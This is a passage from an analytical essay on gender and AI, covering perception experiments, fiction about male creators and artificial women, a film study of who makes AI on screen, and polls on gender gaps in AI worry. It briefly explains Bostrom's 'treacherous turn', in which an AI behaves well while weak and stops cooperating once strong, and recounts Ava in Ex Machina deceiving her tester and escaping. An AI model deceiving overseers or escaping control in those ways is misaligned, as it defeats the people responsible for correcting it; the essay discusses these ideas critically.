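None of these experiments had participants picture a superintelligence. Wong and Kim varied the kind of task ChatGPT performed, not how powerful it was, and comforting a distressed person isn't obviously easier than summarizing an article. Their results suggest that people connect reasoning with men and care with women, but don't show that people would imagine a machine as more male as it became more intelligent.

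Guilbeault and Desikan offer indirect evidence from language. They took about 100,000 English words and phrases that people had rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), and used 12 language models to measure whether each one tends to appear near more masculine or more feminine words. The most feminine tenth averaged 3.42 and the most masculine tenth 2.83, so the masculine terms were more abstract. They suggest that as AI comes to stand for "superior" intelligence, it may strengthen the idea that intelligence is abstract reasoning and therefore male. This would be a modern version of the association Genevieve Lloyd traced back to the Greeks.

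However, the average correlation was only −0.17, so gender accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in abstractness. Abstract verbs and adverbs leaned male, but nouns for events and states were abstract without leaning male. Since "superintelligence" is a noun, the general pattern gives very little evidence of whether the word leans male.

Fiction also includes female machines that rebel. Cross's examples include the robot leader in *Metropolis*, Ava in *Ex Machina* and Samantha in *Her*. Cross argues that men enjoy the obedient female assistant and fear what she will do when she wants more from life than carrying out their requests. On her account, the assistant and the rebel are the same woman at different times. This may be a better theory than the contrast between a female servant and a male master, but it makes the fear of AI harder to use as evidence about gender. If critics count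 both a male tyrant and a female rebel as signs of men's anxiety, they need to say what kind of imagined machine would count against their theory.

The experts' servants can also be male. In *This Is What a Feminist Looks Like*, published in Real Life, Jacqueline Feldman, who designed a chatbot's personality for a living, compares Alexa, who "can't say no", with the machines in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom distinguishes a "genie", which carries out one command at a time, from a "sovereign", which pursues long-term aims on its own. Feldman quotes his remark that the ideal genie would be a "super-butler". She calls his outlook imperial because he wants a captive who is clever enough to work but unaware of its captivity, a criticism that applies equally to male and female servants.

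Researchers could easily test whether people connect a machine's gender with its rank or with its intelligence. They could describe the same machine to everyone, but tell some people that it is about as clever as a good secretary and others that it far surpasses every human mind, then ask each group to name it. To separate intelligence from authority, they would also need to vary whether the machine obeys people or rules them. If people gave the obedient superintelligence women's names and the ruling one men's names, the critics would have strong evidence that people connect gender with rank. If both got men's names, people would be connecting gender with intelligence.

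### When the helper is also the expert

The old contrast was between two sorts of machine, the assistant in the home and the imagined superintelligence of the future. Now a single chatbot can find a bug in a program and comfort the programmer. Wong and Kim's last study suggests that people may tend to think of it as male when it does the first job and female when it does the second, even though the product hasn't changed. Companies could let users choose every voice without changing this habit. Guilbeault and Desikan worry that people will credit a system's reasoning to masculinity while still treating its caring work as feminine.

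The servant and the feared master may also be the same machine. Bostrom uses "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI that behaved well while it was weak becomes strong enough to stop cooperating. (Feldman uses the phrase for the moment when machines overtake people, which leaves out the earlier good behavior.) A pleasant manner is therefore poor evidence that a powerful system is safe. Critics of feminized assistants and people who fear a takeover both have reason to worry about a voice chosen to make people comfortable, because it could also make them less careful. A warm male voice might do the same, though Nass's research suggests that a company looking for a voice everyone likes would find a woman's more easily than a man's.

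UNESCO objected to abuse of Siri because of what it might teach people about women, while a newer rule from Anthropic concerns how people treat the model itself. In October 2026 the company announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*. The ban covers extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, argues that AI isn't conscious and doesn't suffer. Even if he is right, UNESCO's worry remains, because a child who hears someone abuse Siri could learn to talk to women that way whether or not Siri feels anything.

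## What do stories about male creators and artificial women show?

Stories about obedient artificial women are much older than Siri. About two thousand years ago, the Roman poet Ovid told of Pygmalion, a sculptor who disliked real women and carved an ivory one for himself. He fell in love with the statue, and Venus brought it to life. Feminist critics see many later stories, including recent films about AI, as versions of this plot. Some indulge a male fantasy of making the perfect woman, but others mock the fantasy or warn against it, and no story can show by itself what engineers want.

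### One plot in eight versions

| Work | Maker | Creation | What happens to the women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovid's Pygmalion | A sculptor, helped by Venus | An ivory woman | He avoids real women; the statue becomes his wife and has a child |
| *Frankenstein* (1818) | Victor, a student of science | A male creature and half of a female one | His mother dies, a court hangs a servant, the creature murders his bride, and Victor tears up the female creature |
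| *The Future Eve* (1886) | A fictional Thomas Edison | Hadaly, a copy of a singer | The singer and the copy are both lost at sea |
| *Metropolis* (1927) | Rotwang, an inventor | A robot with the face of Maria, a preacher | Rotwang imprisons Maria, who survives; a mob burns the robot |
| "Helen O'Loy" (1938) | Two bachelors | A household robot | The men drop their girlfriends; the robot marries one man and asks to be switched off when he dies |
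| *The Stepford Wives* (1972) | A men's club | Robot copies of the members' wives | The men kill their wives |
| *Her* (2013) | A software company | Samantha, a voice without a body | Samantha outgrows her user and leaves |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Nathan, a technology executive | Ava, Kyoko and earlier models | Nathan destroys Kyoko; Ava kills him and escapes |

In most of these stories the male creator needs a woman, so "creating life without women" describes them poorly. Pygmalion needs a goddess, and in Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's *The Future Eve*, the spirit of an abandoned mother animates Edison's android. Rotwang needs Maria in his laboratory, and the men of Stepford need wives to copy. These men take something from a woman and then discard her or give her no credit. Victor Frankenstein comes closest to doing without women, but the creature he finishes is male. *Her* has no lone male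 inventor.

### Frankenstein's second creature

Mary Shelley's mother, Mary Wollstonecraft, wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* and died days after giving birth to her. In Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Victor Frankenstein dreams on the night his creature comes to life that his fiancée turns into his mother's corpse in his arms. The literary scholar Anne Mellor argues in *Usurping the Female* (1988) that Victor steals women's control over reproduction, which makes women unnecessary even for the survival of the species. She thinks his implicit goal is a society of men only.

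That goes a little far, since Victor is engaged to be married and agrees to make a female companion for his creature. Mellor's better evidence is that he starts the work on a remote Scottish island, then tears the half-finished body apart. His reasons are that he doesn't know what the female creature's character will be, that she may refuse to keep a bargain others made before she existed, that she may prefer human men to her intended mate, and that her children could threaten "the existence of the whole human race". Mellor considers these reasons rationalizations. She thinks Victor is afraid of a woman with desires of her own, and she compares the destruction of the body to a rape.

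Victor's worry about whom the female creature will desire fits this reading well. His other reasons depend less on her sex. He has already made one creature whose character he couldn't predict, and it has killed his young brother. Someone who hesitated today to release a powerful machine that could copy itself might reason similarly without being afraid of women. But Victor never considers making a companion who couldn't have children, so his concern for humanity may not be his whole reason.

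Mellor calls *Frankenstein* a feminist novel in which Shelley portrays Victor's desire as "horrible, unattainable, and finally self-destructive". Victor can't work and love at the same time. He forgets his family, makes the creature eight feet tall because small parts slow him down, and runs away from it once it is alive. Shelley contrasts him with the De Laceys, a poor family who share their work and look after one another.

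Some readers find this unconvincing. A reviewer in the Literary Review called Mellor's route through the novels "convoluted, though stimulating". Gordon (2018), in *Of Woman Born*, points out that *Frankenstein* is not an obvious book for feminists to celebrate, because its women are conventional and die early. But their deaths support Mellor's reading if they result from Victor's ambition. Shelley may also have been condemning neglect more than motherless creation. If Victor had stayed and cared for his creature, most of the deaths might not have happened.

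### Why the robot is a woman

In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis*, workers tend enormous machines beneath a city of the future, and Maria urges them to be patient. The city's ruler wants to destroy their trust in her, so he orders Rotwang to give his robot Maria's face. The false Maria dances for rich men, who become infatuated with her, and then leads the workers in a riot that floods their homes.

*Metropolis* never explains why the inventor Rotwang built a woman when the ruler had ordered mechanical workers. In *The Vamp and the Machine*, the critic Andreas Huyssen offers a historical explanation. He says that eighteenth-century craftsmen built male and female automata in roughly equal numbers, but that after 1800, as people began to fear machines, writers preferred to imagine artificial women. Huyssen concludes that men recast their fear of technology as a fear of female sexuality, because both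 seemed to threaten their control. He also sees in Rotwang the male fantasy of "a creation without mother", but stresses that Rotwang has to overpower the real Maria to achieve it.

Huyssen is most persuasive about how blame shifts during the film. At the start, the machines injure workers, and the ruler's son sees them as a monster devouring men. By the end, the machines need protection from a hysterical crowd that burns a woman, and a viewer could easily forget who owned the machines.

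Huyssen's historical claim is weaker. He supports it with only a handful of stories, and the most famous artificial person of the nineteenth century, Frankenstein's creature, was male. In the novel of *Metropolis*, Rotwang also says that "every man-creator makes himself a woman", which sounds like desire rather than fear. Huyssen replies that a man who desires a woman and a man who fears her both want control, but a theory that fits both feelings is hard to disprove. A woman, Thea von Harbou, wrote both the novel and the screenplay. Her authorship doesn't make the story less masculinist, but it makes the story harder to read as men revealing their own feelings about women.

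Women were writing about runaway female machines even earlier. Julie Wosk's *Artificial Women* describes two comic stories from the 1890s. In M. L. Campbell's story, a husband invents an electric maid with push buttons for a face, who wields an ax and chases a policeman. In Elizabeth Bellamy's, two robot servants wreck the house, and the family returns them to the factory for improvements. Wosk links the stories to fears of fast new machines and of the "New Woman", who smoked, rode a bicycle and wanted the vote. Men's fear of female sexuality can't easily explain why women enjoyed writing such stories.

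### Wives made to order

An essay in Strange Horizons traces artificial women through American science fiction. In Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy", two bachelors buy a robot to cook and clean. Left alone, she learns to love from romantic broadcasts and novels, and one of the men eventually marries her. The feminist critic Beverly Friend called the story "a blatant statement of woman as mere appendage to man". Dominick Grace replied in 1993 that the story works as a warning about building an artificial mind out of sexist fantasies. The narrator admits to adolescent taste, and the men lose their girlfriends in a quarrel over whether to watch a rocket or a favorite actor.

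Del Rey was probably laughing at his bachelors, but he gave them what they wanted. Decades later he still wrote fondly of Helen and of the money the story earned him. Publishers have reprinted it 23 times in English, partly because it is an early example of its kind.

Ira Levin's *The Stepford Wives* is much harder to mistake for an endorsement. Joanna, a photographer and feminist, moves to a Connecticut suburb where the women care only about housework. She learns that the head of the local men's club used to build moving figures for Disneyland. Her husband, who had promised to march beside her for women's rights, lets the club replace her. Levin wrote the novel during the women's liberation movement, and he presents the husbands as murderers who prefer machines to wives who are their equals.

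Other writers attacked the fantasy directly. In Sylvia Plath's poem "The Applicant" (1962), a salesman offers an insecure man "a living doll" who can sew, cook and talk. C. L. Moore sides with the artificial woman in her story "No Woman Born" (1944). After a singer burns in a theater fire, a scientist puts her brain into a metal body. He then insists that she is no longer female and will fail on stage, but she performs anyway and thrills her audience.

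Rachel Ingalls made the plot into a farce in *In the Act* (1987). A wife named Helen finds a talking sex doll in her husband's laboratory, kidnaps it and demands a male one in exchange. She is disappointed with the result and asks her husband to add Italian lessons. She reflects that men "can never create; they only copy" and that this makes them jealous of women. Helen is stating the theory of womb envy, more than twenty years before DeepMind or OpenAI was founded. Ingalls mocks women too, since Helen soon imagines getting rich by selling such dolls to lonely wives and schoolboys.

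Wosk argues that artificial women in fiction increasingly have wills of their own, and that women writers and artists have done much to rework stories about men who create them. She bases this on examples rather than a count, but *Her*, *Ex Machina* and Sierra Greer's novel *Annie Bot* (2024) all fit. In *Annie Bot*, the robot girlfriend is the main character, and she studies programming and tries to escape her owner.

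### The argument over *Ex Machina*

In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*, Nathan invites Caleb, a young programmer at his company, to test whether his robot Ava can think. Ava persuades Caleb that she loves him and needs rescuing. He unlocks the doors, and she leaves him trapped in the house.

Some critics believe *Ex Machina* repeats what it seems to condemn. Ms. Magazine's *How Ex Machina Fails to be Radical* finds the usual message about female robots in the film, that men's lives would be easier if women were sexy, obedient and simple to upgrade. A version of the same essay, Bitch Flicks' *‘Ex Machina’s Failure to Be Radical* (2015), also objects to the film's treatment of race, because the silent sex slave, Kyoko, is Asian, while the robot with a mind and a future looks white. An interviewer for the New Statesman challenged Garland over the nudity. He criticizes men for treating Ava as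 an object, but his camera also treats her as one, and the film doesn't show the men naked.

Other critics think the discomfort is deliberate. Farihah Zaman, in *The Right to Choose*, credits the film with a feminist agenda. A review on Portside interprets Nathan's closet of dismembered female bodies as an image of the violence in treating women as objects. Wosk notes that Ava removes her stockings in front of Caleb for her own purposes, to draw him in. Garland told Gizmodo he wanted a conversation about whether gender belongs to a mind or a body. *Ex Machina* (2016), a post on the blog Wrong Questions, similarly doubts that artificial women raise mainly feminist questions, since it isn't clear what giving a machine a gender means.

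The two sides of the debate over *Ex Machina* are partly discussing different things, its plot and its camerawork. The plot punishes both men for what they want from Ava, and Caleb suspects that Nathan based her face on Caleb's pornography searches, which implicates even Caleb, the kind one. But the camera still lingers on her. A viewer can follow the film's criticism and enjoy the fantasy at the same time, and the critics don't offer evidence of which effect is stronger.

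*Feminus Ex Machina*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, makes the broader complaint that filmmakers perfect the bodies of female AIs and leave intelligence to bodiless computers like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This describes the Stepford wives well, but it fits Ava poorly, since she outwits two programmers, and Samantha even less, since she has no body and becomes far cleverer than the man who loves her.

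### A count of the creators

All these readings depend on stories that critics chose. Stephen Cave, who traced the fear of clever machines to old arguments about who should rule, also worked on a more systematic study. *Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023) examined popular films from 1920 to 2020 to see who creates AI on screen.

The researchers started with 1,413 films, chosen for their revenue, prizes or place on lists of influential films. They found AI in 142 of them and an identifiable maker in 86. According to Scout Barker's *How do you picture AI scientists?*, a summary of the study, they defined AI as "autonomous technology", which included *Metropolis* and *The Terminator* but excluded the Frankenstein films. They assigned gender by the pronouns characters used for one another.

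This produced 116 makers, 107 male and nine (8 percent) female. The male makers were 88 men, ten robots, aliens, animals or AIs, and nine corporations that men ran. The female makers included an alien and an emoji. The first woman, Frau Farbissina in the comedy *Austin Powers*, didn't appear until 1997. Five of the nine were a man's employee, wife or daughter. In *Transcendence*, a fan asks "Dr. Caster" to sign a magazine and means the husband, although the wife standing beside him is also Dr. Caster and an AI researcher.

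Cave and colleagues describe several recurring types of creator. They classed 38 of the 116 makers as geniuses, only one of whom was female. Corporations made the AI in 32 films, and the military did in ten. In 19 films, a man builds a humanlike AI to satisfy a personal desire. They counted nine cases of replacing a lost loved one, five of making an ideal lover and six of a man copying himself. They connect this last type of creator, the man with a personal desire, with womb envy. They cite the mathematician James Lighthill, who suggested, not very seriously, in a 1973 survey of AI research that building robots would be the ideal compensation for men who could not give birth.

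Critics write about the Pygmalion plot most, and some treat it as the main plot of films about AI, but it is fairly uncommon. The 19 films are 22 percent of those with a maker, and a man builds his ideal lover in only about 6 percent. Including the Frankenstein films would probably have raised the 22 percent figure.

The study also found that women had co-directed two of the 142 films and that no woman had directed one alone. This count is based on the gender directors presented at the time, so *The Matrix*, by two sisters who later came out as transgender, counts as the work of men. It also leaves out writers such as von Harbou.

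### Mirror, textbook or blueprint

The simplest explanation for these films is that they reflect existing beliefs. Cave and colleagues compare the 8 percent of female AI makers on screen with the 22 percent of women among real AI professionals. That comparison is a little unfair, because it covers a century of films but only a recent workforce. They also cite a more revealing figure from the Geena Davis Institute, which studies gender in the media. Women made up 8.6 percent of characters working in computer science, almost the same share as in films about AI. Screenwriters therefore seem to picture AI researchers as men because they picture computer scientists that way.

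The stereotype of the male scientist is older than computing. *Frankenstein 2.0*, an article on bioengineers in film, summarizes surveys from the 1950s onward in which people almost always pictured scientists as male, and often as mad and working alone. It traces the image back to medieval alchemists. Films also treat human women in ways similar to artificial ones. USC Viterbi's *Lights, Camera…Stereotypes?* (2022) reports an analysis of a century of films in which other characters were more likely to stare at, kidnap or drug women than men, but more likely to shoot men. If films only reflect the culture, they are good evidence that its images are gendered but little evidence about AI builders in particular.

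Films may also teach the public what to expect. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* named science fiction as the greatest influence on how people see AI, though this is their opinion and not a measurement of public views. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often and HAL next, and neither story is about a man making a woman. If they are right, people have learned more from films about killing machines than from the plot in the table. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) warn in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* that such stories can mislead serious discussion because their makers put entertainment before accuracy.

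The hardest question is whether fiction inspires the people who build AI. Some cases suggest that it does. Sam Altman posted the title of *Her* on the day OpenAI demonstrated its talking model. In the University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, Cave said that Elon Musk and others have deliberately modeled themselves on film characters such as Iron Man. But the director of *Iron Man* has said that Musk was one of the models for its hero, so the influence also ran the other way. I. J. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001* after writing his paper on the intelligence explosion, so his argument came before the film.

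Fiction may affect who builds AI as well as what the builders want. Cave and colleagues cite a survey in which 63 percent of women working in science and technology called Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, a role model. This is limited evidence, because a woman can admire Scully without having chosen her career because of her, and one of the organizations behind the survey was 21st Century Fox, whose studio made the show. Jocelyn Steinke's *Adolescent Girls’ STEM Identity Formation and Media Images of STEM Professionals* (2017) concludes that popular media helped create the stereotype of the male scientist as well as spread it. That would help explain why few women build AI, but not people's motives for building it.

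Companies now sell something close to Helen O'Loy. An essay in *Strange Horizons* quotes a 2024 warning from a lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that "AI girlfriends are neither girls nor friends". The essay holds American science fiction partly responsible for the desire for such products. But lonely men might want them without having read any science fiction, in which case del Rey and the companies were just appealing to the same customers. Researchers could learn more by asking AI engineers and, say, bridge engineers which stories they loved before they chose a career. They would also need to ask what the engineers took from those stories, since *Ex Machina* can encourage some viewers to build a machine like Ava and discourage others.

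In *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* (2026), Vinícius Portella describes *Her* and *Ex Machina* as full of "stale misogynistic fantasies" and suggests that powerful people may be chasing a delusion because "they all watched the same movies". The essay gives no evidence of what they watched or how it affected them. Even if their ambition came from the movies, Portella would have needed to examine the machines to judge whether it was achievable.

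## Do women worry about AI more than men, and what would that prove?

Critics who say that men project their own wish to rule onto machines often point to who warns about AI. Pamela McCorduck noticed that very few women wrote alarmed articles about it, and Kate Crawford said the loudest voices were affluent white men. But people who publish warnings are a small and unusual group, and pollsters who survey the public mostly find that women worry about AI more than men do. The gap is clearest on general questions about the future and disappears on some specific dangers, including job losses. The question that matters most to the critics' argument is human extinction, but pollsters' headline figures on it usually combine men and women.

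### The public and the experts

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares ordinary Americans' views of AI with those of people who work on it. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults chosen to represent the country. That summer and autumn, it also surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States who had written for or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Other questions covered the next 20 years and people's own lives.

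| Answer | Men in the public | Women in the public | Male experts | Female experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 15% | 7% | 53% | 30% |
| More concerned than excited | 46% | 55% | 11% | 24% |
| AI's effect on the US will be positive | 22% | 12% | 63% | 36% |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 32% | 37% | 12% | 23% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 31% | 18% | 81% | 64% |
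| I will one day trust AI with important decisions | 18% | 9% | 58% | 30% |

Pew describes the gender gap as wider among experts than among the public, which is true in percentage points. The share who expected AI to have a positive effect on the country was 27 points higher among male experts than female experts, compared with a 10-point gap between men and women in the public. But men in both groups were roughly 1.8 times as likely as women to expect a positive effect, so the two gaps are about the same as ratios.

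Profession predicted people's views of AI better than gender did. Female experts were twice as likely as men in the general public to be mainly excited about AI, and about half as likely to be mainly concerned.

The expert figures are less reliable than the public ones. Only 12 percent of the people Pew identified completed the survey, and 21 percent of those who did were women. The answers from these roughly 210 women have a margin of error of about 7 points. A 27-point gap is too large to be chance, but it may partly reflect what the experts study. The 21 conferences included large meetings on machine learning and smaller ones on fairness and ethics. If women were more common at the smaller meetings, they would be more likely than men to study AI's harms. Their worries fit this explanation. Female experts were far more worried than male experts about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information,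 but the two groups were similarly worried about job losses and AI that impersonates people.

### Newer polls

The gap persisted into 2026. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that, among 5,119 American adults surveyed in February, 43 percent of women and 36 percent of men expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 68 percent of women and 58 percent of men thought it was advancing too quickly. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults conducted a month later, 44 percent of women and 32 percent of men were "very concerned" about AI.

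Women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned about AI in only some of the 25 countries covered by *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). The gap was large in Britain, where 47 percent of women and 32 percent of men were mainly concerned. Age differences were more widespread, with people over 50 more worried than young adults in most of the countries. If being a woman were enough to make someone wary of AI, the gender gap should appear in every country.

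American men and women are equally likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, at 65 percent each in a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026) and YouGov. Similar shares, 77 percent of men and 79 percent of women, believed that AI companies were trying to replace human workers. Pew's earlier survey likewise found little difference between men and women in the general public on most specific worries. The exception was that more women than men, 63 percent compared with 52 percent, were highly worried that AI might leave people less connected to one another.

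Women worry about much the same things as men but are gloomier about AI overall, partly because the sexes differ more in hope than in fear. In February 2026, men were 11 points more likely than women to expect AI to have a positive effect on society, while women were only 7 points more likely to expect a negative one. On AI's effect on their own lives, the gaps were 12 and 6 points. Quinnipiac's poll is an exception, with a 9-point gap in excitement and a 14-point gap in concern, counting everyone who was at least "somewhat" excited or concerned.

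### Who fears extinction?

Many Americans take the idea of extinction from AI seriously without giving it much thought. In a 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). When YouGov asked about concern instead of likelihood in late 2024, 36 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, as reported by MarketingProfs. Pew asked about "major harm to humans", which could mean much less than extinction, and 35 percent of the public and 20 percent of the experts thought it extremely or very likely within 20 years. All of these figures combine men and women.

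*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) comes closer. It reports the share of women among people worried about each AI risk. Women were 54 percent of the 1,864 people worried about job losses, 55.5 percent of the 965 worried about terrorism, and 50.5 percent of the 1,400 worried about "loss of human agency". If about half of everyone surveyed were women, this last fear was about equally common in both sexes. But "loss of human agency" could mean either that a machine seizes control or that people gradually leave their decisions to an app.

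Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent of AI researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. The other 97 percent have not necessarily dismissed extinction, since a researcher could think it quite possible and still worry more about something happening this year. The figure combines women and men.

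The evidence therefore doesn't show that women fear a catastrophe more than men do, but it also gives critics no reason to treat that fear as mainly male.

### Attitudes to risk

The most detailed attempt to explain the gap is a study by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, published in PNAS Nexus in January 2026. In November 2023 they surveyed 3,049 members of YouGov's online panel in Canada and the United States. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweighed its benefits for themselves and their communities. NDTV gives the averages as 4.38 for men and 4.87 for women. Both are below the midpoint, so on average neither men nor women thought the risks were greater.

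The researchers also measured people's general attitude to risk with lottery questions, which typically offer a choice between a sure sum and a gamble that might pay more or nothing. Women were more cautious on average, and Newswav's *Women are more sceptical of AI than men* reports that women who were less averse to risk had views of AI similar to men's. The researchers then looked at how people's views changed with the certainty of AI's economic benefits. Women were more skeptical than men only when the benefits were uncertain, according to Northeastern University (2026), where Magistro works.

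This suggests that men and women may not disagree much about the facts. Suppose a man and a woman both think a new AI system is equally likely to create or destroy 100 jobs in their town. Neither has misjudged the odds, but he is willing to try it and she isn't, because losing a job would hurt her more than gaining one would help.

This explanation has limits. A preference for safe bets itself needs explaining, and people with small savings or children to feed have good reason for it. The data are three years old and come from volunteers on an online panel. The study was also about economics, and someone willing to gamble $1,000 may not want to gamble with the survival of humanity, so we may learn little about fears of extinction from the lottery answers.

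### Jobs, familiarity, trust and politics

The same researchers found that exposure to AI at work also mattered. A woman whose job AI could do has more reason to be wary than a man whose job is safe. But Fortune (2026) reports that women saw more risk than men whether AI threatened their jobs or was likely to help them work better, so exposure can explain only part of the gap.

Another theory is that women are wary of AI because they use it less. Pew found that in 2024, 39 percent of American men and 28 percent of women had used a chatbot. By February 2026 the figures were 50 and 47 percent, so the gap had nearly closed. Yet the gap in optimism about AI's effects was 10 points in 2024 and 11 in 2026. The comparison is rough because Pew slightly changed the wording of both questions. Men are also still more likely to use chatbots daily (27 percent, compared with 20 percent of women). But if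 lack of experience were the main cause of women's wariness, the gap in optimism should have narrowed at least a little as women caught up over a year and a half.

Familiarity with AI does not reliably reduce worry either. Half of the people who told Quinnipiac that they knew "a great deal" about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew "hardly anything". Adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 55 percent of them were mainly concerned in June 2026, up from 31 percent in 2021. Worry may also cause unfamiliarity, because worried people may avoid the technology. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* suggests that women act on some worries more than men do. Among people who feared AI's effect on mental health, 12 percent of women and 24 percent of men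 used it frequently, but among those who feared a loss of human agency, about 11 percent of each sex did.

Distrust of institutions explains little of the gap between men and women in the general public. In the CBS News poll, 35 percent of men and 30 percent of women thought government policy would ensure appropriate uses of AI, and nearly identical shares of each thought AI companies wanted more power for themselves. Among experts, trust that AI's designers consider women's perspectives may matter more. Half of the male experts Pew surveyed, but only 27 percent of the female experts, said designers did this at least somewhat well. A woman who works in the field and thinks her colleagues overlook women has reason to expect worse results from what they build.

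Politics explains little of the gap between women and men, because American women's lean toward the Democrats is too small. In Quinnipiac's poll, 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned, a gap of 21 points. Suppose 55 percent of women and 45 percent of men were Democrats, everyone else was a Republican, and party affected both sexes equally. Politics would then make women 0.10 × 21 = 2.1 points more likely than men to be very concerned, but the actual difference was 12 points.

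### The white male effect

Researchers found a similar gap long before ChatGPT. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz published a survey in which 1,275 white and 214 nonwhite Americans rated the risks of hazards such as nuclear waste and cigarette smoking. As in earlier studies, white women saw more danger than white men did. But nonwhite men and women gave similar ratings, and white men gave lower ratings than everyone else. Much of the difference came from about 30 percent of the white men, who rated the risks very low and tended to be richer, better educated, more conservative and more trusting of the authorities than other people. Researchers later named this pattern the "white male effect".

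The finding is evidence against the idea that women are cautious by nature, since nonwhite women should then have been more worried than nonwhite men. Flynn and his colleagues suggested that power, status and trust mattered more. People who run and profit from a technology may find it less threatening than people who have no say in it.

Later studies have narrowed the effect but not eliminated it. In 2007 Dan Kahan and colleagues, including Slovic and Mertz, traced it to white men who favored social hierarchy and individual freedom from regulation. They argued that such men play down a danger when admitting it would threaten activities that give them status, such as owning guns or running industries. In 2011 Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found that conservative white men were especially likely to deny climate change. The same year, Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid found little difference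 between men and women in Sweden, and suggested that the country's greater equality between the sexes might be the reason. They also found that people with foreign backgrounds saw more risk than other Swedes.

Worry about AI doesn't obviously fit the white male effect, which would lead us to expect more worry among nonwhite people. In Pew Research Center (2026), 43 percent of white adults expected AI to harm society, compared with 36 percent of Hispanic adults, 35 percent of Black adults and 24 percent of Asian adults. White men could still be unusually relaxed if white women were unusually worried, and we can't rule this out because Pew's tables list race and gender separately. But for white men to be less likely to expect harm than Black adults as a whole, more than 51 percent of white women would have to expect it, at least eight points more than women in general.

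The effect is also awkward for the critics, because it is about powerful men worrying too little, while the projection argument is about powerful men worrying too much. Critics can reconcile the two by saying that such men ignore dangers to other people but worry about the one machine that might replace them. If so, wealthy white men should be less worried than others about biased hiring software but more worried about an AI takeover, which would be easy to check.

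### Who is right?

The gender gap can't show by itself that men discount danger, though some people read it that way. Suppose women on average put their chance of losing their jobs to AI within five years at 20 percent, and men put theirs at 10 percent. If 20 percent of both sexes then lose their jobs, the men were too relaxed. If 10 percent of both do, the women were too worried. If 20 percent of women and 10 percent of men do, both were right, because AI was more dangerous for women. This last possibility is a serious one, since Euronews (2026) points out that sexually explicit deepfakes and layoffs linked to AI have already hurt women disproportionately.

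To show that men discount danger, researchers would have to collect forecasts like these and compare them with what happened. They could do this for job losses and fraud, but not for extinction, because no one would survive to make the comparison.

Others take the gap as a sign that women know less about AI. They need to show that women do know less, that learning more would reduce their worry, and that the better-informed view is more accurate. The evidence for the first point is mostly self-reported. In Pew's 2026 survey, 55 percent of men and 41 percent of women said they had heard a lot about AI, but people can hear a lot about AI without understanding it, and men may be readier to claim that they understand it. Quinnipiac's results and the gap among experts, who all know a good deal about AI, count against the second point. The experts' optimism is weak evidence for the third point,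 because they chose to work on AI and 76 percent of them expected to benefit from it personally.

The study of risk attitudes weakens both readings. If two people agree about the odds and only one wants to take the bet, they differ in what they want, not in courage or in knowledge of computing. We can't learn from a poll whose preference should decide whether a company builds a dangerous machine.

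### What is left of the male fantasy

The polls are a problem for critics who call the fear of AI a male fantasy. If women fear a catastrophe as much as men do, the fear probably doesn't come from men's habit of ruling. Critics could answer that women can share masculinist thinking. That is consistent with their definition, but if they don't accept women's fears as evidence against the theory, they can't cite the fact that the loudest voices are male as support for it.

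A better answer separates the fear of superintelligence from the wish to build it. Moravec's hope of leaving his body and Musk's plans for Mars are wishes, and Zylinska mainly criticizes people who expect technology to rescue them. A woman who worries about AI may be worrying about what men with such wishes will do. The polls give this answer some support, because the gap between men and women is usually wider for hope than for fear, and male experts are far more enthusiastic than female ones.

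The gender gap gives the feminist reading modest support. Only 22 percent of American men expected AI to be good for society in 2026, so most men don't share even the mildest version of the wish for transcendence. Optimism about AI can also reflect ordinary hopes, such as better cancer treatment, rather than a wish to live forever in a computer. In Pew's 2024 survey, the largest gender gap among the public was over medicine, where 54 percent of men and 34 percent of women expected AI to do good.

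Critics can add that men and women may mean different things when they tell a pollster that AI worries them. For example, a woman may be thinking of an employer reading her messages, while a man may be thinking of a machine overthrowing the government. The female experts' concern about data misuse and bias fits this suggestion, but the public's answers mostly don't, because men and women outside the field name much the same dangers about equally often.

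A better survey would ask people separately whether they want anyone to build superintelligence, whether they expect it to seize power by itself, and whether they expect other people to use it to seize power. It would include both AI engineers and people in other jobs, and report the answers by gender. If men mostly feared that the machine would seize power and women mostly feared that its owners would use it to do so, the projection argument would be much stronger. If women were just as likely as men to expect the machine to take over, the argument's defenders would have to explain why women, who have so much less experience of ruling, share a fear that the argument attributes to rulers.

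## Do religion, money or rivalry explain the same talk better than gender?

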